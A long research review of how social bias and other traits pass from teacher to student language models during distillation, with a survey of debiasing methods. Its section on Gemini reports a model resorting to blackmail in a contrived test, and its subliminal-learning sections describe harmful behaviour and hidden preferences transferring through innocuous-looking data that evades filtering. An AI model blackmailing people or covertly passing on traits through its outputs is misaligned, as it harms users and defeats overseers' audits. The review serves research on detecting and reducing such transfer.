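In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) found that human annotators had marked tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive disproportionately often, and that models based on BERT reproduced this bias. Balancing the training data made the models fairer on gender but not on race. A teacher's labels could plausibly pass on the same bias if they contained it.

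In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment. They trained a teacher to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained a larger student on the labels the teacher gave to other people. They measured unfairness as the difference between how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women. For example, if it did so for 25 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the unfairness would be 5 percentage points.

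The student was about as unfair as its teacher, so there was no sign that distillation amplified the bias. The researchers then trained another teacher with a penalty for treating the sexes differently. A student trained on its labels was fairer, even though the student's own training had no such penalty. This is good evidence that the labels carried the bias.

The main experiment differed greatly from the usual case. Its teacher had 14 million parameters and its student 410 million, whereas distillation normally goes from a large model to a small one. The task was to predict income from a few facts about a person, rather than to judge something the person had written. The measure also counts any difference between the sexes as unfair, including one that reflects real differences in income.

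A teacher's labels could also spread bias when developers use them to select training data for other models. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A classifier trained on those scores then filtered 15 trillion tokens of web text down to the 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. Developers train new language models on such collections, so a bias in the scores could affect models that have no other connection with Llama.

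Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Data Caricatures* how often African American Language, their term for the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, appears in such collections. They found it in about 0.03 per cent of the documents in FineWeb, the collection to which the classifier was applied, and 0.0009 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu, about one-thirtieth as often. The estimates are rough, because when native speakers checked documents that the same detection program had picked out of another collection, they found features of the variety in fewer than half.

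Some of the drop may be justified, since a filter for educational pages will remove song lyrics and social media posts in any variety of English. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. To find out how much Llama's scores contributed to the drop in FineWeb-Edu, researchers could train the same classifier on people's scores for the same pages.

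## Traits passed on through text that does not mention them

Deleting stereotyped sentences from a teacher's text may not stop a student from inheriting the bias, because a student can pick up a teacher's preference from text on an unrelated subject. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. In their best-known example, the preference is a liking for owls. There is much less evidence that social bias spreads in the same way.

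### The owl experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
2. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
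4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time. The definition of inheritance requires this comparison, and the difference of more than 48 percentage points is the preference the student inherited.

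The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher gave harmful answers, and a student trained on its numbers did too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. If the lists had contained a code for "owl" that any reader could work out, other models should have learned it as well.

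A student's answers depend on whether its teacher was told to love or hate something, not only on what that thing was. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers told to love owls named the owl as their favourite 9 per cent of the time, and students of teachers told to hate owls never did. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65 and 3 per cent. But students of teachers told to hate owls or crimson still gave those words a higher probability than the untrained model did, so they had not simply copied the dislike.

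Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes an explanation for how lists of numbers could pass on a preference. Inside a model, the probabilities of some unrelated words are linked. An instruction to love owls makes "owl" more probable, which also makes certain numbers slightly more probable, so they appear more often in the teacher's lists. The student learns to favour those numbers, and the same link then makes "owl" more probable for the student. A model with different links would learn to favour the numbers without also coming to favour owls.

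### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. If further training has changed the teacher slightly, one small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

An invented model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. The teacher and student both start with the two weights at 0. The model's score for a certain number is *a* + *b*, and its score for owls is *b*. Training raises the teacher's *b* to 1, so both of its scores are 1. The student trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights contribute equally to that score, so a small step raises both, say to 0.1, and the student's owl score rises to 0.1. If training continues until the number scores match, both weights reach 0.5, and the student's owl score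 is half the teacher's.

If a student instead computes the number score as *a* − *b*, training it to match the teacher raises *a* and lowers *b*. When the number scores match, the student's owl score is −0.5, so the same training signal has pushed it away from the teacher's preference.

For a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains to reduce the squared error, the general rule is approximately

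student's step · teacher's change = η × (change in the teacher's outputs)².

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results, and η is the step size. A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. In the example, the student's step is (0.1, 0.1) and the teacher's change is (0, 1), so both sides equal 0.1.

The theorem does not fully account for the experimental results. It allows for a step that brings the student no closer to the teacher, and a student that moves closer overall may still not acquire a particular trait. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher's preference came from an instruction and its weights had not changed.

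It also covers only a single step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may not keep moving the student toward the teacher once the teacher is far from their shared starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested learning over many training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

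The student nevertheless recognised 55 per cent of digits on average over 100 runs, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 per cent. Guessing would give about 10 per cent. About 78 per cent of the training steps pointed at least slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition, but the average alignment was tiny, with a cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this alignment from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The alignment therefore caused the transfer, at least in this small network.

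Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, attribute such results to the layers that the two kinds of output share. In their experiments on the same kind of task, the transfer occurred only when the teacher and student started with identical weights.

### How easily the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, which uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The add-on's size depends on a setting called its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

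The transfer also depended on the system prompt. An untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. At the best rank, a student of a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when tested without one.

A reply from July 2026, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, traces part of this fragility to the training settings. Students picked up the preference at every rank tested when the step size suited the rank and they trained on 250,000 lists of numbers instead of 10,000. Training all the weights also passed on the preference, but the effect came close to LoRA's only as the number of lists grew towards a million. Repeating the same 10,000 lists was less effective than adding new ones.

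In one run described in the reply, the student's probability for "cat" rose steadily from the start, but "cat" hardly ever appeared in its answers for the first thousand steps because the program that picked the words excluded improbable ones. An audit that examines only a student's text could miss an inherited bias at this stage.

### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an account that doesn't need shared weights. It rests on an observed regularity in how instructions change a model's probabilities. If *s* is an instruction such as "You really love owls", *p* a prompt and *r* a reply, then

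log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ v(s) · ψ(p, r).

The left side is how much the instruction raises or lowers the log-probability of the reply. On the right, v(s) is a vector for the instruction and ψ(p, r) is a vector for the prompt and reply. The formula is called log-linear because the logarithm is the product of these two vectors. If the product is positive, the reply, even one made of numbers, is correlated with loving owls.

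Each correlation may be weak, but they add up. Suppose an instruction makes half of a teacher's usual replies 20 per cent more probable and the other half 20 per cent less probable. A single reply reveals almost nothing about the instruction. But among 10,000 replies, about 6,000 will come from the favoured half, compared with about 5,000 without the instruction. According to lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), training on many such replies moves the student towards how it would behave if it had received the instruction itself.

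The theorem attributes the transfer to the weights that teacher and student share. The log-linear account instead assumes that different models have roughly the same vectors for prompts and replies, which would let a trait pass between model families. This account also covers teachers that have only received an instruction, as in the owl experiment.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the account on ordinary preference labels, which record the better of two replies. They selected the examples most correlated with a behaviour, leaving out any directly about it. A student trained on English examples selected for "respond in Spanish" answered in Spanish, and such effects carried over to students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also contrasts this transfer with the original kind of subliminal learning, which carries over less readily.

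These experiments show the effect of deliberately selected data. In ordinary distillation, nobody selects examples for their correlation with a stereotype, so the correlations would be weaker and could partly cancel out. Syla and Li describe the effect as strengthening tendencies that the student already has. If so, common stereotypes might be easier to pass on than an arbitrary preference, since most language models have learned them from web text, but the notes include no test of this.

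### Gemini's traits and the failure of filtering

In June 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues looked at traits that a real family of models had acquired without anyone planning it. Their post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage at which a model trains on example answers, often written by another model. They studied three traits of Gemini:

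- It expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- It doubts that the year is really 2026.
- It resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

They trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash, taken from before this stage, on different teachers' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers but not when other companies' models had, so the teacher's text was largely responsible. Distress depended much less on the teacher.

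The researchers then tried to remove the two traits. They identified the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date, to target doubts about the date, and the 540 whose answers involved role-play, to target blackmail. Deleting these examples had almost no effect, but keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with ones from other models removed the traits.

Engels and colleagues suggest that when examples of a behaviour are missing, related behaviour fills the gap. The same could happen with social bias. If a developer deletes everything a teacher wrote about nurses, the student will still have to choose a pronoun when a user asks about a nurse, and it may follow the pattern in the teacher's other text. Replacing the deleted text with new answers would show the student a different pattern.

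They count their results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different weights. The student also showed less doubt about the date than its teacher but blackmailed more often, so it did not simply copy each trait. One possible explanation is that the remaining answers contained mild versions of the behaviour that the filter missed. Another is that the student inferred from all the answers together what sort of assistant would write them, and adopted the rest of that character. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

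Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found similar results with openly available models. One experiment tested a political slant, which is closer to social bias. The teacher, a Qwen model, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. A small Llama model denied about 1 per cent before training. After training on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts, it denied about 35 per cent, even though Conmy had deleted every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China.

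The classifier had flagged only four answers, so the slant must have come from text on other subjects. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible, in which case the text was more closely related to the slant than it seemed. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to about 5 per cent.

### Whether social bias travels this way

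*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that a liking for Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that targeted social biases can pass to a student through innocuous text, and that the extent depends on the teacher and its compatibility with the student.

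In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait. An ordinary teacher's bias is weaker and more diffuse, like the slight lean towards family in GPT-3's stories about women. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues call the traits they tested simplistic and leave more complex ones to later research. None of these studies tested whether an ordinary teacher's portrayal of women and men passes to a student through text about something else. A test could compare stories written by two copies of a student, one trained on the teacher's answers to maths problems and the other on answers from another source.

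Neither Alpaca nor West and colleagues' student started from its teacher's weights, so shared weights cannot explain much about either model. The risk seems greater when a company trains a new model on text from another version of the same base model. It may also be greater when the student's starting weights come from the teacher, which Kitkana and Arora describe as a common way to improve distillation.

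Using a different base model from the teacher's reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the traits in Conmy's experiments passed between unrelated models. Removing stereotyped sentences from a teacher's text may therefore leave some of the bias. A developer who has filtered the text still needs to test the student, preferably by checking its word probabilities as well as its answers, and with the system prompt that users will encounter.

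## Methods for reducing bias during distillation

Deleting stereotyped sentences from a teacher's text can leave its bias in place, so several methods change what the student learns instead. In the most detailed experiment, most of the improvement came from swapping the gendered words in the training text, which doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. The improvement didn't carry over to other tests of bias.

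### Swapping gendered words

In 2022, Gupta and colleagues published one of the earliest methods for reducing a student model's bias during distillation. Other methods could already reduce it afterward. The researchers reasoned that a fair model should continue "She works as a" and "He works as a" in much the same way.

The main tool is counterfactual role reversal, which swaps the gendered words in a text to produce the same text about the other gender. A program looks up each word in a list of pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and replaces any match with its counterpart. For example, a sentence about somebody's father playing the drums becomes one about somebody's mother playing the drums.

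The program ignores context, so it makes mistakes. The researchers checked 500 swapped sentences and found errors in 22 (4.4 per cent), mostly because a pronoun no longer matched a name. For example, the program changed "he" to "she" in a sentence about the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia.

Gupta and colleagues added the swapped texts to the student's training text. They also used them to change the teacher's probabilities.

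### Four ways to change the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, the teacher calculates the probability of every possible next word twice, once after the original words and once after the swapped ones. Let z be the logarithm of a word's probability after the original words, and z′ the logarithm of its probability after the swapped words. Gupta and colleagues tried four ways of combining z and z′ into a target for the student.

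The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.10 after "She works as a" and 0.02 after "He works as a".

| Operation | New logarithm | "nurse" after "She" | "nurse" after "He" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | z | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | max(z, z′) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of logarithms | (z + z′) / 2 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Plain average | log[(eᶻ + eᶻ′) / 2] | 0.06 | 0.06 |
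| Swap | z′ | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The new probabilities may not add up to 1 over all words, so a final step rescales them.

Swapping reverses the teacher's gap between genders, while the other three operations remove it. The mean of logarithms gives a low probability to any word that is very improbable for one gender. If "nurse" had a probability of 0.10 after "she" and 0.0001 after "he", the mean of logarithms would give about 0.003 and the plain average about 0.05.

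### Results for texts about professions

Gupta and colleagues distilled the small version of GPT-2 and measured gender balance with the equitability ratio, where 1 means balance. They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text (lower is better). A perplexity of 40 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words.

| Model | Average equitability ratio | Lowest ratio for any group of professions | Perplexity |
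|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 0.311 | 25.17 |
| Ordinary student | 0.492 | 0.237 | 40.88 |
| Changed probabilities: mean of logarithms | 0.499 | 0.242 | 40.91 |
| Changed probabilities: maximum | 0.565 | 0.313 | 41.11 |
| Changed probabilities: plain average | 0.576 | 0.321 | 41.11 |
| Changed probabilities: swap | 0.587 | 0.303 | 41.22 |
| Swapped text added | 0.748 | 0.497 | 40.93 |
| Swapped text added, and maximum | 0.901 | 0.713 | 41.73 |

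Changing the probabilities at best reduced the student's bias to roughly its teacher's level. Adding swapped text made the student considerably more balanced than its teacher. Combining the two methods worked best, but raised perplexity by about 2 per cent.

Developers may not need to reduce bias during distillation itself. Gupta and colleagues also took a published student that had learned from GPT-2 through ordinary distillation and trained it further on original and swapped text, without a teacher. Its ratio reached 0.869, with a perplexity of 41.63. The comparison isn't exact because the published student had already trained on more text, but the advantage of the combined method seems small.

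### Why the swapped text did most of the work

The distillation loss has one term for the training text and one for the teacher's probabilities. Changing the teacher's probabilities affects only the second term, so the student can still learn stereotypes from the text. Adding copies of the text with gendered words swapped affects both terms, because the student also receives the teacher's probabilities for the new sentences.

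A variation on the nurse example shows why the combination works best. Suppose the training text and the teacher both give "nurse" a probability of 0.10 after "she" and 0.02 after "he", and the two terms have equal weight. If a developer corrects only the teacher's probabilities, using the plain average, the best student gives "nurse" 0.08 after "she" and 0.04 after "he". Correcting only the text gives the same result, provided the two openings are equally common. With both corrections, the student gives "nurse" 0.06 after either pronoun.

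In the experiment, swapping the text helped far more than changing the probabilities, although this example makes the two corrections look equally useful. A likely reason is that the changed probabilities have no effect until a gendered word has appeared. After "The nurse said that", there is nothing to swap, so the original and swapped contexts are identical and the teacher still gives "she" a higher probability than "he". Swapped text helps here because, for every sentence in which the nurse is "she", it adds one in which the nurse is "he".

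The test depends on this kind of choice. Its openings, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", usually don't specify a gender, and the ratio depends on which gender the model then introduces. The changed probabilities may have helped only because the training passages were long, and so "he" or "she" had often appeared earlier in them.

When the small GPT-2 was both teacher and student, changing the probabilities with the maximum actually lowered the ratio from 0.561 to 0.489. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the biased training text was the stronger influence.

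### Tests that did not improve

The most balanced student showed more bias than the ordinary student on all three word-association tests. On the test of names with career and family words, for example, it scored 0.532, compared with 0.314 for the ordinary student. A score of 0 means no association.

The researchers also trained classifiers on top of the models to predict people's professions from their biographies. They measured the average difference between women and men in how often a classifier recognised a profession correctly. This difference was about 0.10 for every model, including the most balanced student. Deleting words such as "he" and "Mrs" from the biographies reduced it to 0.066, so a task-specific remedy worked better than a fairer student.

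The equitability ratio also ignores how a text describes people, and Gupta and colleagues did not test for this.

### Making "he" and "she" equally probable

FairDistillation, which Delobelle and Berendt developed for BERT and similar models, changes the teacher's probabilities for gendered words. A developer writes rules stating which words should be equally probable, and during distillation the method replaces the teacher's probabilities for those words with their average. If the teacher gives "he" 0.60 and "she" 0.20 for the blank in "___ is a doctor", the student's target becomes 0.40 for each.

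This corrects the choice of gender, which Gupta and colleagues' changes to the probabilities do not, but the rule applies everywhere, even where the context makes the gender clear. In "My grandmother said ___ was tired", the student's target would still give "he" and "she" equal probabilities. The student also trains on the uncorrected text, which should teach it the right pronoun, but Delobelle and Berendt did not test whether it does. They leave rules that consider context to future work. When they tried a programming language that allows more complex rules, it often took more than half a second per training example, which was too slow.

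In English, the bias results were mixed. On the test of whether a model links well-paid jobs to "he", where a positive score is stereotypical, the new student scored −0.16. An ordinary student already scored −0.27, so the rules added little. On a second test, the new student scored 0.25 and the ordinary student scored −0.55. The new student's score is closer to zero, but the paper also says that lower scores are better, and by that standard the new student did worse.

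The Dutch student's general preference for male pronouns decreased more clearly. It ranked "he" an average of 3.98 places above "she", compared with 6.66 for a student distilled the ordinary way. It ranked "she" first for 15 professions, while the teacher did so for one. But its score for linking jobs to "he" was 1.14, about the same as the teacher's, so it lost the improvement that ordinary distillation had brought. Delobelle and Berendt explain that the rules correct the general preference while still letting context influence each answer. Some Dutch job titles also indicate gender, so part of the association is legitimate.

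A brief experiment in French also looked successful, but the researchers were not native speakers and did not feel qualified to evaluate it properly.

However, the English student scored lower than DistilBERT on all eight general language tasks. The largest drop was in judging whether sentences are grammatical, from 51.3 to 38.5. Its accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 92.8 to 85.5 per cent, although it had fewer reviews to train on. The rules may not be the main cause of the lower scores, because the student also started from random weights and learned from different text. In Dutch, the new student scored within about one point of the ordinary one on every task.

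### Starting with a debiased teacher

A developer could instead debias the teacher first and then distil it as usual. Pawelczyk and colleagues' census experiment supports this, since a student that learned from a fairer teacher's labels was also fairer. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* is less encouraging, although it concerns a different kind of bias.

The study examines models that rely on shortcuts, which are clues that usually lead to the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. For example, a model that compares sentences may classify two sentences as equivalent if they share most of their words, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

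The study used four tasks, two with text and two with photographs. In the text tasks, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. In the photograph tasks, they had to tell land birds from water birds, with the background as a misleading clue, and decide whether celebrities have blond hair, with the celebrity's sex as a misleading clue.

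The researchers trained teachers with eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, and trained others normally for comparison. One of the methods first trains a deliberately weak model, which mainly learns shortcuts, and uses its answers to steer the main model away from those shortcuts. The researchers then distilled each teacher into students of several sizes. They measured reliance on shortcuts as a model's accuracy on ordinary examples minus its accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails.

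Students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. The transfer worked best when teacher and student were similar in size, and a larger teacher sometimes made the results worse. In one comparison, switching the smallest student to a larger teacher raised the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

The researchers also compared the distilled students with students of the same size that used the same methods without a teacher. Distillation mostly improved accuracy on ordinary examples and made almost no difference on difficult ones, so the gap between the two widened.

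The researchers propose three ways to preserve more of the teacher's improvement:

| Remedy | How it works | Average difference between the teacher's and student's gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary distillation | 12.7 points |
| Better data | Train both models on data in which shortcuts are less useful | 8.2 |
| Gradual distillation | Distil through a series of models, each slightly smaller than the last | 9.9 |
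| Teacher's weights | Start the student with the teacher's first few layers | 11.5 |

The exact figures are doubtful. The paper reports differences of 5.1 points in ordinary accuracy and 7.3 points in difficult accuracy, so the two gaps can differ by at most 12.4 points, but it reports a larger difference. The order of the remedies is more plausible, since improving the data addresses the source of the shortcuts.

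Starting with the teacher's weights might also make it easier for the student to pick up the teacher's hidden traits. Delobelle and Berendt chose random weights to avoid passing on stereotypes by accident.

The study's tasks have right answers, so a model that uses a shortcut eventually makes a mistake, but a model can show social bias without making one. A story about a kind nurse and a brave soldier contains no error, and a stereotype can even improve accuracy when the test data reflect the same inequality. The task about hair comes closest to social bias, because a model that associates blond hair with women may overlook blond men. The rest of the study shows that the effect of training a teacher against one kind of error may be lost in distillation, but it can't show whether a student would portray women fairly if its teacher did.

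Another difficulty, according to *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), is that a teacher unaffected by a misleading attribute may be hard to find. The paper's method averages the teacher's internal vectors for an image and a counterfactual version of it, then trains the student to match that average for both images. This is similar to Gupta and colleagues' plain average, but it requires access to the teacher's internals.

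### Passing on reasoning instead of fairness

In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) tried to make models fairer without training them on anything about fairness. They suspected that some stereotyped answers come from careless reading. Their teacher, a Qwen 32B model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, generated reasoning and answers for a large set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which had no answer in the text. The researchers discarded every example with a wrong answer and trained smaller models on the rest.

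They then tested these models on BBQ questions about age, religion and nationality, but not gender. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, averaged over the three subjects.

| Version of the model | Text lacks the answer (%) | Text contains the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.5 | 71.0 |
| Told to think step by step | 10.2 | 75.6 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 70.9 | 64.7 |
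| Trained on the teacher's reasoning and answers | 82.8 | 93.4 |

Training on the correct answers from the original question set, without the teacher, produced more than four-fifths of the improvement on questions where the text lacks the answer. In training, the model learned to write "Not in background" for such questions, and the BBQ test asked for the same phrase. Much of the apparent gain in fairness may therefore come from learning when to use that phrase. The model's initial score of 14.5 per cent also looks unusually low. Luo and colleagues, using a different set-up, measured 80.0 per cent for the chat version of a Llama model of the same size.

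The teacher's reasoning made a clearer difference when the text contained the answer. Training on reasoning made the model much better at these questions, while training on answers alone made it worse, probably because it became too likely to answer that the information was missing.

The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When Kabra and colleagues trained the model only on examples where the teacher's answer was wrong, accuracy fell to about 15 per cent on both kinds of question. Training on a fifth of the good examples worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

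These results show that distillation can improve a student's performance on a fairness test. The study gives no BBQ scores for the teacher, so it's unclear whether the student inherited fairness from it. The study also reports accuracy but not the BBQ bias score, so most of the remaining mistakes could still reflect stereotypes.

Other studies suggest that the benefit is not general. *FairReason* (2025) points out that research of this kind has not examined how the effect varies with a model's size, training method or data. In *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026), three large models answered BBQ questions, then answered again after being told to remove any bias. A Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average bias of the three. Kini and colleagues' results for DeepSeek's smallest student also suggest that the benefit is not general.

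### Methods from 2026

Recent methods try to avoid the unnatural sentences that word swapping can produce. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gendered words and then have a larger model rewrite each sentence with more context. They train the small model on the rewritten sentences, except those on which its uncertainty is highest.

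To measure a sentence's uncertainty, the researchers generate several rephrasings of it and group those with the same meaning. The sentence is uncertain if the probability is spread over many meanings. They then discard the most uncertain sentences, for example the top 30 per cent.

The method reportedly reduced bias more than plain swapping did in five small models, including DistilBERT and Llama 3.2 1B, and preserved more of the models' fluency. But the rewriting could add new stereotypes, because it is meant to make the sentences resemble the ordinary training text from which models learn stereotypes. If sentences about male nurses are harder for the small model to interpret, the filter might also remove them more often than sentences about female nurses.

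In *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, Islam (2026) had a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write messages urging people to support climate action or get vaccinated, each for a reader of a given age and gender. A larger teacher model, Qwen 32B, then revised the messages. In some versions of the method, it rewrote matched messages together so that both had a similar tone, certainty and emotional pressure. A program rejected revisions that improved one measure but worsened another too much, and the student trained on the best of the remaining revisions.

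No version of the method was best on every measure, and some reduced bias on one subject but increased it on the other. Training the student on preferences between revisions reduced the difference in formality between messages for men and women from 0.071 to 0.007 for climate, but increased it from 0.035 to 0.045 for vaccination. Another version reduced the gender gap in persuasive style from 0.84 to 0.75 for vaccination, but increased it from 0.83 to 0.88 for climate. Islam therefore recommends choosing a method separately for each use and checking it on several measures.

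*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simpler method for classifying hate speech with DistilBERT. The method raises the temperature for hateful examples, so that the teacher's probabilities become more even and influence the student less. But the teacher is not necessarily biased on every hateful text, and it may be more biased against a harmless comment in a minority dialect, for which this method would not raise the temperature.

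Sometimes a developer has only the finished student, without its teacher or training data. For this situation, Shubham and colleagues propose a repair that uses pairs of good and bad answers. It looks for new parameters that minimise

change in outputs + β × preference loss + (λ/2) × (change in parameters)².

The first term measures how much the student's predictions change on other text, which is used in place of the missing training data. The preference loss is lower when the student favours the good answers. β and λ set the balance between the three terms.

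In students distilled from GPT-2, the repair improved ethics scores by 5 to 9 per cent and truthfulness scores by 2 to 5 per cent. Perplexity rose by at most 1.56 per cent. A developer could use pairs of stereotyped and neutral answers in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed from the teacher | Needed from the developer | Works with a closed teacher? |
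|---|---|---|---|
| Changed probabilities (Gupta and colleagues) | All word probabilities | List of gendered word pairs | No |
| Swapped text (Gupta and colleagues) | Nothing extra | List of gendered word pairs | Yes |
| Equal probabilities (Delobelle and Berendt) | All word probabilities | Words that should be equally probable | No |
| Swapped and rewritten text (Parihar and colleagues) | Text | List of gendered word pairs | Yes |
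| Reasoning (Kabra and colleagues) | Written reasoning | Questions with known answers | Only if it shows its reasoning |
| Revised pairs (Islam) | Text | Groups to compare, measures of bias | Yes |
| Repair (Shubham and colleagues) | Nothing | Pairs of good and bad answers | Yes |

Two other methods do not suit closed teacher models. Ahn and colleagues' mixup needs the teacher's outputs for blended word vectors, and *Residual-as-Teacher* needs a teacher that the developer can retrain. Li and colleagues' warnings and masks need only text, as does the most effective part of Gupta and colleagues' method, so developers can use these with closed teachers.

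The methods that rely on pairs of words are hard to extend beyond two genders. Replacing "she" with "they" can also mean changing "was" to "were", which a list of gendered word pairs can't do. FairDistillation can make three or more words equally probable, but each must be a single token in the model's vocabulary. This excludes many names, especially those of minority groups, because the models split them into several tokens.

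Kabra and colleagues' method doesn't require a list of groups, while Islam's can compare several, and the experiments included four age groups. Gupta and colleagues tried their method on four racial groups by randomly replacing names and words such as "Asian-American" with those of another group. The student's texts became somewhat more even-handed, but the improvement was much smaller than for gender. Gupta and colleagues replaced first names and surnames independently, so some people ended up with names that did not match.
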